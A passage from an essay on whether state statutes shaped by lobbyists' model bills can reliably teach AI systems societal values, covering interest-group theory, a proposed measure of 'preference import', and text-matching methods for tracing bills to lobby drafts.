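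Supporters do have a case. Southeast Texas Record's *Louisiana Lawsuit Abuse Watch supports asbestos litigation transparency bill* describes a similar act in Utah as an attempt to stop "double dipping," in which a plaintiff's lawyers seek money from several trusts while also fighting a lawsuit for the same person. A legislator who understood both the delay and the double dipping could have voted for the act in good conscience, while another could have voted for it because the word "transparency" sounded honest. An AI system cannot tell the two votes apart by reading the statute, and only the informed vote is evidence about how to treat dying claimants.

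Model bills that increase the penalties for human trafficking also come from outside the legislature, but their authorship matters much less. Nearly everyone condemns trafficking, a legislator can tell roughly what such a bill does from its title, and the people it is meant to protect did not write it. Most legislatures would probably have passed something similar without the model bill. A drafter's preferences could still enter through details such as the definition of the offense or the length of the sentence. An AI system could safely learn from these laws that trafficking is a serious wrong, but if it also learned that society considers a particular sentence the just one, it might be learning the view of one advocacy group.

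Legislators may be least informed about acts from the Uniform Law Commission. The Uniform Commercial Code requires written evidence for most contracts to sell goods worth $500 or more, and probably few of the legislators who voted for it had a view on that figure. They endorsed a trusted process and the benefit of having the same rule as neighboring states. Sponsors of other model bills gave the same reason. Bo Watson, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, defended a compact that lets health professionals work across state lines, which is useful only if many states adopt similar terms. Uninformed voting does little harm when the drafter has no stake in the outcome, and commissioners who draft a sales law usually have less at stake than an insurer who drafts an asbestos law. But an AI system shouldn't conclude from the code that Americans consider $500 morally significant.

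Right to Try is a harder case because voters endorsed it directly. The laws let terminally ill patients take drugs that have passed only the first phase of clinical trials, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* confirms that most of the state laws came from the Goldwater Institute's model. Goldwater paid for focus groups to test the name, together with Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a hospital chain that wanted experimental drugs to boost its business. Forty-one states enacted a version before Congress passed one in 2018. Arizona's legislature put its version on the ballot in November 2014, and 78.47% of voters approved it, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Terminal Patients' Right to Try Referendum, Proposition 303 (2014)*.

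That is a far better record of public endorsement than most statutes have. Arizona's voters also showed in 2018 that they would not approve everything a think tank proposed. They rejected, by 65% to 35%, a law that offered school vouchers to every student, and the voucher campaign had also drawn on model legislation from Goldwater and others. So an outside draft can match what the public wants, but the legislature's approval doesn't guarantee that it does.

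The Arizona vote on Right to Try still needs careful reading. The Arizona Secretary of State's official guide, *2014 What's on My Ballot?* (2014), printed the measure's full text, including a clause saying that manufacturers need not supply any drug. It also printed an argument from the measure's legislative sponsor, who told voters that fewer than 1,200 patients in a year had received FDA approval for expanded access, the existing route to unapproved drugs, while 500,000 people die of cancer annually. A reader would naturally have concluded that the FDA was turning people away. In fact, the FDA authorized 7,110 of 7,176 requests for individual patients in fiscal years 2010 to 2015, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). Right to Try leaves drug companies free to refuse, and a former FDA official told the site that they refuse far more often than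 the FDA does.

Later use of the law fits that account. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs that companies supplied under the federal act from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. It counts drugs, not patients, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 17,806 individual requests that the FDA approved through expanded access in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, but the new route is clearly little used. Jeffrey Singer, a Cato Institute fellow who supported the federal act and was a longtime visiting fellow at Goldwater, now says the act failed. He and Alison Bateman-House, one of its critics, agree that the campaign made more people aware of expanded access.

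The most reasonable inference from the Arizona vote is that people want dying patients to have a chance at promising drugs. The vote is much weaker evidence that they wanted to remove the FDA from the decision, the part of the policy that Goldwater added. A system that learned both from the text would have absorbed a widely shared value along with a preference of the drafter.

### Preference import as a comparison

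Measuring preference import takes a comparison. Let L be the enacted statutes, and let L* be the statutes that the same legislatures would have enacted if every group had had its proper share of influence. Apply the same learning method to both, and let w be the weight that the resulting system gives to a certain group's preferences. Then, for that group,

preference import = w(L) − w(L*).

If a system gives insurers' interests a weight of 40% after learning from the actual statutes and would have given them 25% after learning from the fair ones, the imported preference is 15 percentage points. The figure is negative for groups that get less than their fair share. Because the learning method is the same in both cases, mistakes the system would make with any body of law mostly cancel out. The formula doesn't measure copying, so a trafficking bill copied word for word from a lobby's draft can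 import almost nothing.

Nobody can observe L*, and it isn't obvious how to imagine it. An Independent Institute review of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's book *Special Interest Politics* observes that calling special interests a distortion implies a comparison with a world in which they play no role in politics. That world would also lack the American Heart Association and the veterans' organizations, and its legislators would know less about heart disease and veterans. Murt asked WHYY whether "special interest" meant the insurance industry or advocates for the homeless. The sensible comparison is with a world in which groups have their proper influence, but someone has to decide how much influence is proper.

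In *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge answered colleagues who wanted courts to be tougher on laws that well-organized groups had obtained. He granted that such groups have more influence than their numbers would suggest. But he objected that calling this influence "disproportionate" requires a baseline of proper influence, which interest group theory does not provide.

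In one of Elhauge's examples, a city's landlords, who are better organized than its tenants, get a rent control ordinance repealed. Someone who thinks rent control is efficient will say the landlords captured the council, while an economist who thinks it inefficient will say they undid an earlier capture by sitting tenants, who had gained at the expense of people still looking for a home. In another example, a racist majority mildly favors a law that oppresses a minority, and the minority cares so much more that it organizes and blocks the law. The minority's influence far exceeds its numbers, but hardly anyone would call that a defect. Elhauge concludes that anyone who already has a standard for who should have won can apply it directly to the law, and that talk of excessive influence adds nothing.

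Nay turned to statutes so that developers wouldn't have to choose a moral standard themselves. If they need such a standard to identify the statutes shaped by lobbying, they can't correct an AI system for that influence without making the choice Nay wanted them to avoid.

A partial answer is that Elhauge was asking whether courts should condemn a law, whereas Nay makes the factual claim that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe. Citizens' beliefs are therefore the baseline for testing Nay's claim. In the example of the racist majority, the statutes give the minority's wishes more weight than a count of citizens' beliefs would. The statutes do import preferences in this case, but a system that learned from them would have better values than one that learned from the majority. Preference import thus measures how inaccurately statutes record citizens' beliefs, and an inaccurate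 record can occasionally be the better moral guide. The answer is only partial because "what citizens believe" can mean at least three things.

The simplest baseline gives every person's present opinion equal weight. Researchers can estimate it from surveys, and it stays close to Nay's words. Elhauge objects that it ignores intensity, so a majority that cares little always defeats a minority that cares a great deal. It also gives no answer where most people have no opinion. Fellner, in *A Public Choice Analysis of Judicial Deference*, argues that stricter review by courts would raise economic welfare without harming respect for majority preferences. This argument uses both welfare and majority preference as baselines, and the two conflict whenever most people want something inefficient.

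A more demanding baseline is informed majority opinion. Elhauge cites a version from Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence, who in 1990 defined general-interest policies as those that an informed public would ratify if it could organize and monitor officials at no cost. Elhauge doubts that polls or referendums can reveal this opinion, because organized groups supply much of voters' information and influence which questions get asked and how.

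Polls on access to drugs support his point. STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Americans’ Attitudes About Changing Current Prescription Drug & Medical Device Regulation* (2016) found that most adults did not favor measures to speed up new drugs and devices after hearing that faster access could also mean more harmful or less effective treatments. The Goldwater Institute later commissioned a survey to support a follow-up to Right to Try. Gounder's *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control* reports that 90% of respondents said it was important for patients with terminal or rare diseases to get promising treatments before full approval. Gounder objects that almost nobody would call such access unimportant. The two results are compatible, since STAT and Harvard asked about drugs in general and Goldwater asked about patients with terminal or rare diseases,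 but only the STAT and Harvard question mentioned the risks of faster access.

The third baseline is what people would decide after fair deliberation, in which they hear everyone affected on equal terms and answer one another's reasons. It can account for how strongly people care about an outcome, because a patient with mesothelioma can explain to the others what a year's delay means. It is also the hardest baseline to observe, though a panel of randomly chosen citizens can approximate it for one question at a time. Someone still has to choose the witnesses and frame the question, and a lobby would want to control both choices.

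For some statutes the choice of baseline hardly matters. Tougher penalties for trafficking would probably pass under any baseline. Few people have an opinion about whether a sale needs written evidence, but an informed public or a citizens' panel would likely accept whatever rule let merchants trade across state lines. The choice matters a great deal for Right to Try. If the baseline is present opinion, the Arizona vote suggests that the law imported little or nothing from organized interests, but an informed public might have kept the FDA's review and left out Goldwater's addition. Few people probably have an opinion about the asbestos act, and informed citizens would have to weigh the delay for dying claimants against the risk of double payment. The act's authorship and title are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how those citizens would decide.

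## Why organized groups get more weight in legislation

The backers of the asbestos act had a finished draft, a lawyer to testify for it and sponsors in at least 32 states. Many of the people it will affect don't yet know they have mesothelioma, so they could hardly have lobbied against it. Economists and political scientists have tried since the 1960s to explain why contests over legislation are so often lopsided, and one of their models estimates how much extra weight the organized side gets.

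### Why small groups organize more easily

The economist Mancur Olson gave the basic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a million people would each gain if some law were repealed. Each of them would benefit whether or not they worked for the repeal, and one person's work makes no noticeable difference, so each does best to leave the work to others. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people won't act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something else, such as coercion, makes them contribute. Ostrom, a political scientist, notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis." In his encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008), Olson adds that small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

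The textbook *International Trade Theory and Policy* gives the example of trade protection for textiles, in which each textile firm gains $1 million and each of 100 million consumers loses $2. Hardly anyone would write to a legislator to save $2, but a firm with $1 million at stake can afford a lobbyist. If there are 100 firms, the policy takes $200 million from consumers to give the industry $100 million, and legislators may hear only from the industry.

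Large groups do sometimes organize. Oliver (2014) points out that African Americans and women have built much larger social movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. A large group has more resources and is more likely to contain the minimum number of committed people that a movement needs. Olson's argument is probably strongest where each person loses too little for anyone to become committed, as in the textile case. The asbestos act fits neither account well, because relatively few people lose by it, but each loses a lot and is too ill to campaign for long.

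### Regulation as something industries seek

George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, took up Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers do (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Industries may want cash, but they often prefer rules that keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. The official reason for the quota was national defense, so anyone who read the quota as evidence of values would have concluded that Americans would pay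 a great deal for a secure oil supply.

Stigler argued that voters let organized groups get more weight in legislation because elections are infrequent and cover every subject at once. Unlike a shopper comparing two products, a voter has little reason to study an oil quota, since one vote won't change it. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. Stigler concluded that the political system carries out "many strongly felt preferences of minorities" and disregards weak preferences, even those of a majority. If he was right, statutes reflect what people wanted strongly enough to organize for.

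Stigler's evidence came largely from state law, which makes it more relevant here than most work on regulation. In the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railroads for short hauls. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

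Stigler's results on occupational licensing were weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members and if more of them lived in large cities, where organizing is easier. All nine statistically significant estimates matched his predictions, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust."

An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses, with Stigler's "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a less absolute version from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist: a regulation can benefit the public on balance and still favor established companies. Proving to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small ones.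 The 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms made banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out. Peltzman's version is easier to defend than Stigler's, but it is still a problem for anyone who uses statutes as evidence. A system might correctly learn from drug law that people want safe medicines, and also learn to favor companies that can afford to comply.

### Lobbying as free labor

Stigler saw lobbying as a purchase that an industry pays for with votes and resources. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, found this hard to reconcile with what lobbyists do. Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they don't need to buy. Hall and Deardorff also remark on how little legislators would be getting for their votes. The typical contribution from a political action committee, the usual channel for an industry's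 campaign money, was well under $1,000. One careful study they cite found that farm groups had won votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only $180.

In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy", Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to allies. A legislator cares about many issues but has the time and staff to make progress on only a few. A lobbyist who shares one of her goals offers free research, speeches, counts of likely votes and ideas for amendments. This help works like a matching grant, because she has to put in some effort herself to use it. In one of their examples, a legislator likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment and tells her assistant to drop what he is doing and work on it, so the lobbyist's issue moves forward and something lower on her list doesn't get done.

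A model bill fits this description well, since it saves a legislator and her staff most of the work of developing a policy. Melissa Melendez of California fits the theory too, because she had a goal first and then found a model bill to serve it. Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, whose members have far more staff than most state legislators. The subsidy presumably helps state legislators more, which would help explain why legislatures with less capacity copy more.

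The theory also weakens the argument that a legislature's endorsement makes a lobby's draft its own judgment. If Hall and Deardorff are right, most sponsors sincerely agree with their bills, so each statute is evidence of what its sponsor believes, but there is a bias in which of those beliefs become law. As they put it, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Suppose a state senator wants to stop asbestos plaintiffs from collecting twice and also wants more clinics in rural counties, but only the asbestos idea comes with a draft and an expert witness. If many legislators are in her position, the statutes will contain a great deal about asbestos trusts and little about clinics, even though no legislator voted against their conscience.

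### A model of policy for sale

None of these theories gives a number for the extra weight. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, built a model that does. It is about tariffs, but similar reasoning applies to any law with winners and losers. Some industries have lobbies and others do not. Each lobby lets the government know, at least implicitly, how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximizes

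G = C + aW.

Here C is total contributions, W is the population's total welfare in dollars, and a is how much the government values a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Even a selfish government cares about W, because its chances of reelection depend partly on how well off voters are.

Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, restate the central result. In equilibrium, if a small change in policy is worth one more dollar to a lobby's members, the lobby offers one more dollar for it. An organized person's gain therefore enters the government's calculation twice, as a contribution with weight 1 and as part of total welfare with weight a. An unorganized person's gain enters only as welfare. The government acts as if it were maximizing

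(1 + a) × (welfare of organized people) + a × (welfare of everyone else).

An organized person counts twice as much as an unorganized one if a = 1, and about 1.02 times as much (50 to 49) if a = 49.

With a = 1 and 100 textile firms, protection scores 2 × $100 million for the industry minus 1 × $200 million for consumers, which is zero. The government is indifferent, and with one more firm it would enact the policy. With a = 49, it would enact the policy only if the industry gained more than $196 million.

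Suppose an AI system assumes that this government's laws express the society's values and looks for the weights that would make the laws consistent with one another. When a = 1, the system might see the government enact a law that gives an industry $101 million at a cost to consumers of $200 million, and reject one that gives the industry $99 million at the same cost. Equal weights cannot explain the law that passed, but weights of about 2 to 1 explain both decisions. With enough laws, the system would recover the true ratio very closely. But it would wrongly conclude that the society considers a textile owner's dollar twice as important as a shopper's, when the ratio only reflects which side had a lobby.

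This gives a rough estimate of the size of preference import. Suppose half the population is organized and a fair record would weight everyone equally, a baseline that Elhauge would dispute. With a = 1, organized people get two-thirds of the total weight instead of half, so the import is about 17 percentage points. With a = 49, it is about half a point. A language model learns from statutes far less directly than this calculation assumes, and statutes rarely state who gains or by how much. But the calculation shows what a perfect learner would pick up, so better learning methods would not remove the bias.

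### Estimates from US trade policy

The model also predicts the tariff on each product:

t / (1 + t) = [(I − s) / (a + s)] × (z / e).

In this formula, t is the tariff rate, I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, s is the share of the population that lobbies represent, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. If lobbies represent half the population and z/e = 1, an organized industry gets a 50% tariff when a = 1 and a tariff of about 1% when a = 49. An unorganized industry gets a negative tariff, meaning the government subsidizes the imports that compete with it, by 25% when a = 1.

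Goldberg and Maggi (1999) fitted the *Protection for Sale* formula to US trade barriers in 1983. They used barriers other than tariffs, such as antidumping duties and limits that other countries had agreed to place on their exports, because governments negotiate tariffs jointly and the formula assumes that each acts alone. They estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* equal to 49. The 95% confidence interval for the weight on welfare ran from 0.97 to 0.99, which corresponds to values of *a* between about 32 and 99. Across that range, an organized person counts only 1% to 3% more than an unorganized one.

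This surprised Goldberg and Maggi, who had expected lobbying to matter more. Their 1997 draft had already put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. They attribute the result to low US protection, since the average industry's barriers covered only 13% of its imports. The data still ruled out a government that cares only about welfare.

Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, doubt that the estimate means much, for two reasons. First, every industry in the data made campaign contributions, so on a literal reading every industry was organized. Goldberg and Maggi therefore classed an industry as organized only if its contributions exceeded a threshold, reasoning that firms also contribute to influence domestic policy. But the formula assumes that the government has no domestic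 policies to offer. When Ederington and Minier let the government subsidize production directly, the model predicted free trade for every industry, because a direct subsidy is a cheaper way to help a lobby. Second, the industries classed as unorganized received protection, although the formula predicts that the government would subsidize their foreign competitors.

In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) question whether the standard test can distinguish the Grossman-Helpman model from simpler ones. They simulated a world in which organized industries get protection whenever imports surge, with no auction of policies, and the test still produced estimates consistent with the model. Estimates of *a*, the weight a government gives welfare relative to contributions, also vary a lot by country and method. Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga used a method that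 needs no data on contributions and found that *a* was about 3 for India's government. They consider this estimate, which gives organized people a third more weight than others, more plausible than the US figures.

Even if a was 49 for US trade in 1983, applying that number to state statutes would be a mistake. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman 2000) presents a later version of the model with two kinds of voters, those who know the issues and those whom advertising can sway. The parties weigh contributions against the welfare of the knowledgeable voters alone, and they give welfare more weight when more voters are knowledgeable. Import barriers on steel and cars were front-page news in the 1980s, whereas hardly anyone follows asbestos trusts, so a is probably much lower for the asbestos act. A high value of a also means only that policy came close to maximizing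 total income, but Nay needs statutes to reflect what people value, which may include things that don't maximize income.

### When groups check one another

The extra weight disappears if everyone has a lobby. Grossman and Helpman (1995) point out that when all voters belong to some group and all industries are organized, the groups cancel out one another's attempts to transfer income to themselves. They note that the economist Gary Becker reached a similar result in 1983 with a different model of competition between pressure groups. This is the best reason to think that lobbying does limited damage, because the more wasteful a favor is, the more its victims have to gain by fighting it. Textile protection, for example, costs consumers twice what it gives the industry, so consumers could outspend the firms and still come out ahead if they could organize as cheaply.

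Some of Stigler's own findings support this view. Unlike most of the occupations he studied, veterinarians serve a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, who could organize against licensing and the higher fees it would bring. States with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. In the contest over truck weights, the railroads did worst where farmers had the most trucks. People who stand to lose from a law may not need their own lobby if an organized group shares their interest. Clothing stores that buy imported cloth have a reason to oppose textile protection on their customers' behalf, and lawyers who represent asbestos patients have a reason to oppose the asbestos act.

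The pluralists, political scientists who saw politics as a balance among many competing groups, thought that people exaggerated the power of lobbies. Hall and Deardorff describe a classic 1963 study of trade policy in which Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found that lobbyists mostly acted as "service bureaus" for legislators who already agreed with them. Hall and Deardorff accept this description but reject the conclusion that lobbies' power is exaggerated, because in their theory lobbyists gain influence by providing this service. Arthur Bentley offered an older defense of group politics. According to the Independent Institute review, he thought it had the advantage of registering how strongly people feel, which Elhauge says a simple count of opinions ignores.

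These arguments hold only to the extent that the losers can organize or find an ally. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates imply that lobbies represented 84% to 88% of Americans, but the figure is very imprecise and concerns people's interests as producers in an industry. A steelworker with mesothelioma may have a union that lobbies for steel tariffs but nobody who lobbies on asbestos trusts. Groups that can't afford research or professional lobbyists also have less help to offer legislators. Hall and Deardorff stress that public interest groups without money for campaigns do get access to Congress, but they also cite research that found a "tremendous predominance" of business interests in federal lobbying.

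### What it takes to show capture

People often call a law that favors an industry captured, and they usually trace the idea to Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Capture occurs when a group, by its own action, steers law or regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. It is a much stronger charge than preference import, which can occur when sincere legislators accept help with some of their goals and have no help with the rest.

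Each part of the definition needs its own evidence. Someone who calls a statute captured has to say what the public interest required, in enough detail that others can dispute it, and show that the statute departs from it in the group's favor. They also need evidence that the group's efforts caused at least some of the departure, because a law can benefit an industry that did nothing to get it.

Stigler's statistics on truck weights don't meet this standard. They show that the limits matched the railroads' interests, but legislators could have protected railroads without any lobbying, perhaps to save local jobs. The payload rule in Texas and Louisiana is better evidence. A truck does no more damage to the road when it serves a second railroad station, so the rule has no obvious public purpose, and Stigler considered the railroads' part in it "incontrovertible."

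The evidence that the group promoted the asbestos act is unusually good, since reporters traced both the draft and the witness who testified for it. The evidence that the act works against the public interest is weaker, because supporters can point to plaintiffs who collect twice for the same illness. To show causation, researchers would have to ask, for each of the 12 states that enacted it, whether the legislature would have passed something similar without the draft. The text of the statute can't answer that, but interviews with sponsors and records of earlier bills on the subject could help.

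## How text matching traces bills to lobby drafts

To study whether a lobby's draft changed what a legislature did, researchers first need to know which bills came from the draft. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* estimates that state legislatures consider roughly 70,000 bills a year. The printed bills don't name their outside authors. Researchers therefore use computers to search for text reuse, meaning the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, mainly with a method that comes from genetics.

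### Aligning half a million bills

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, including many that failed. It used shared wording as a general measure of how similar the policies in two bills are, not as a way to find lobbyists.

Comparing every pair of bills would take about 125 billion comparisons, far too many for a slow method. Linder and colleagues used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills for each bill. The engine takes 25 five-word phrases that are common in the bill but rare in the rest of the collection, and ranks the other bills by how well they match those phrases. This left about 225 million pairs to compare closely.

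Linder and colleagues used the Smith-Waterman algorithm for the close comparison. It was published in 1981 for matching genetic sequences. It lines up two strings of words and finds the stretch where they agree best, while tolerating small differences. The researcher chooses a match score for each pair of identical words, a mismatch score for each pair of different words, and a gap score for each word that has no partner in the other text. Linder and colleagues set these at 3, −2 and −3, the values that had worked best in an earlier test on 165 bills that experts had labeled by hand.

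Their example is a pair of bills from Alaska and North Carolina that each add a "compact for a balanced budget" to the state's laws. With these scores, the best alignment of the opening words is as follows.

| Alaska | North Carolina | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | 4 matches, +12 | 12 |
| (no word) | a | gap, −3 | 9 |
| new | new | match, +3 | 12 |
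| sections | article | mismatch, −2 | 10 |
| to read: article | to read: article | 3 matches, +9 | 19 |
| 6 | 80 | mismatch, −2 | 17 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | 5 matches, +15 | 32 |

The phrase about the budget scores only 15 by itself. Connecting it to the earlier words gives a higher score, even with a gap and two mismatches. Just before "is amended," the Alaska bill has "section 1.AS44.99" and the North Carolina bill has "chapter 143." Including those words would lower the score by 4 points, so the alignment leaves them out.

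The computer finds the best alignment by filling in a grid, with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Let M(i, j) be the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. Then

M(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 3, M(i, j−1) − 3, 0 },

where s is 3 if the two words match and −2 if they don't. The options are to pair the two words, to leave one or the other without a partner, or to give up and start again from zero. The highest number in the grid is the score, and tracing the steps back from it recovers the matching passage. Linder and colleagues also charged more for the first word of a gap than for the words after it, because a person who inserts a long phrase has still made only one change.

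More than half of the 32 points in the example come from words like "is amended by adding," which could appear in a bill on any subject. Such boilerplate can easily outscore real policy. A New Jersey bill opens with the words "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State of New," and an identical clause in another state's bill would earn 14 matches, or 42 points. Linder and colleagues therefore compared the vocabulary of each matching passage with that of 1,000 other matching passages picked at random, and discounted the score accordingly:

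adjusted score = score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000 passages).

If the average similarity were 0.5 for the enacting clause and 0.2 for the budget passage (both invented figures), the scores would become 21 and about 26. The budget passage would then rank higher, as it should, because wording found everywhere is poor evidence of a shared policy.

Most pairs of bills share almost no text. The median score before the discount was 18, the equivalent of six matching words. Only about 1.3 million of the 225 million pairs scored above 100, and about 43,000 scored above 1,000.

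### Whether high scores indicate shared policy

Linder and colleagues checked their scores against three outside sources. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan organization that assists legislators, publishes tables of bills on the same subject. Using 1,000 bills from these tables, the researchers tested whether a high score predicted that two bills came from the same table. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that came from the same table, was very high for scores above 100. Recall, the share of all same-table pairs that the method flagged, was close to zero. The low recall is less serious than it seems, because two bills on the same subject may share no wording and may even have opposing aims.

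The researchers then used an earlier study that inferred which states tend to follow which others from the order in which they adopted policies over 35 years. Pairs in which one state tends to follow the other had total scores about 46% higher than other pairs. Finally, the researchers compared the ideologies of the bills' sponsors. For a typical pair of bills, ideology made hardly any difference to the score, but the very high scores were concentrated among pairs whose sponsors had similar views.

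These results are good evidence that a high score usually indicates a shared policy. But none of them is about lobbying, and legislators who copied like-minded colleagues in other states would produce the same results. The same problem affects the article's finding that about 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. Linder and colleagues attribute this difference to the Republican Party's more unified ideology. ALEC's conservative model bills might also explain some of it, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

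### Word counts and known models

Cosine similarity takes less computation than alignment. It reduces each text to a list of word counts and measures how closely the proportions agree, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical proportions. Because it ignores word order, "the employer may sue the worker" and "the worker may sue the employer" score 1. With Linder and colleagues' settings, alignment gives the pair 10 points out of a possible 18, which at least shows that they differ.

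In the test with the tables of bills, alignment did slightly better than cosine similarity. It scored 0.17 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.15 for cosine similarity and 0.06 for random guessing. A perfect score is 1. Alignment should help more when only a small part of a bill is borrowed. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship program, gives the example of a lobbyist who writes one page of a 900-page bill. That page would barely affect a comparison of word counts across the whole bill, but alignment can find it.

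The program's fellows built the Legislative Influence Detector, or LID, to find such pages. Linder and colleagues compared bills with one another, whereas LID also compares them with about 2,400 model texts collected by the fellows and other groups. A user pastes in a bill, a search engine picks the 100 most similar documents, and the Smith-Waterman algorithm highlights the matching passages. LID adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. The fellows found a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100, which requires at least 51 matching words. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more real borrowing, so a journalist about to accuse a senator of copying needs a high one, while a researcher who will read every match can use a low one.

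In 2015, Wisconsin's governor signed a ban on most abortions past the 19th week of pregnancy. LID's best match was a 2012 Louisiana bill, nearly identical apart from misspellings and details like "16" for "sixteen." The source of the wording was missing from the collection of model legislation, so someone who trusted the top match would have credited Louisiana. According to Data Science for Social Good, the fellows found the source by searching Google for some of the copied text. It was on the website of Doctors on Fetal Pain, which promotes the view that a fetus can feel pain at 20 weeks.

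### Reconstructing a model nobody has seen

*Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) describes LobbyBack, a system that tries to rebuild model text that isn't public from the bills that copied it. LobbyBack first sorts bills into clusters that share a lot of wording. It keeps only the earliest bill from each state, since legislators often reintroduce failed bills and the repeats would distort the result.

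Within each cluster, LobbyBack groups sentences that seem to be versions of the same sentence and aligns them word by word. If a word appears at the same position in more than half of the versions, it goes into the reconstruction. If no word has a majority, LobbyBack lists the alternatives. For example, if one state's bill refers to the Department of Motor Vehicles and another's to the Department of Transportation, the reconstruction shows both names at that position. This shows where states adapted the text and where they left it alone.

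To test LobbyBack, Burgess and colleagues collected 1,846 model bills whose text was available. They found matching clusters for 360 of them and tried to reconstruct 122. LobbyBack's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.6. The reconstructions were useful but far from faithful copies, even though these were favorable cases in which more than half of each model's sentences had close matches in the bills. A simpler program that picked the most typical sentence from each group did about equally well on F1, but LobbyBack's sentences were somewhat closer to the models' actual wording, especially in large clusters.

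Burgess and colleagues then ran LobbyBack on the whole collection of state legislation and got 4,446 clusters. Each cluster is a lead, and a journalist or researcher still has to check whether its text came from a lobby draft. Eytan Adar, one of LobbyBack's creators, said in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked* (2016) that some sources are obvious, "but we can't always confirm."

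### Methods based on language models

Alignment rewards only identical words in the same order. With Linder and colleagues' settings, an intact 100-word passage scores 300. Replacing every third word lowers the score to about 133, and replacing every second word lowers it to about 50. Swapping the two halves of the intact passage lowers its score to 150, because the alignment can match only one half.

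Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, tried to recognize this kind of rewriting with language models. People labeled 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress, using five categories from "unrelated" to "identical." The best language model reached an F1 score of 77 out of 100 on new pairs, while Smith-Waterman alignment reached 38. The two methods were much closer on whole sections that other researchers had labeled, where the correlation with the human labels was 58.2 for the language model and 57.5 for alignment. The language model seems much better at choosing the right category but only slightly better at ranking pairs by similarity. Someone who wants a list of likely copies to read through mostly needs the ranking.

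More recent work often uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so two passages can have similar embeddings without sharing words. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) splits 91 model AI policies into 1,854 overlapping 200-word pieces and compares each piece with descriptions of 31 policy features. For each feature, it keeps only a policy's best-matching piece, so that one relevant passage doesn't get lost in a long document. The paper uses this technique to find which policies deal with which subjects, but it could also help find a borrowed and reworded clause in a long bill.

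Embeddings make mistakes that alignment avoids. *Project Alexandria* (2025) reports that scientific abstracts often remained highly similar to the originals even when their words were heavily scrambled, and that similarity scores couldn't show whether facts and numbers agreed. A bill that lets patients sue within two years could look almost the same as one that gives them ten. Embeddings also reflect a text's source. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed that signal from embeddings of Supreme Court case summaries by different publishers, and the share of true matches that one small model placed in its top ten rose from 49% to 61%. Without such a correction, two Texas bills on different subjects might look more alike than a Texas bill and the Ohio bill it came from.

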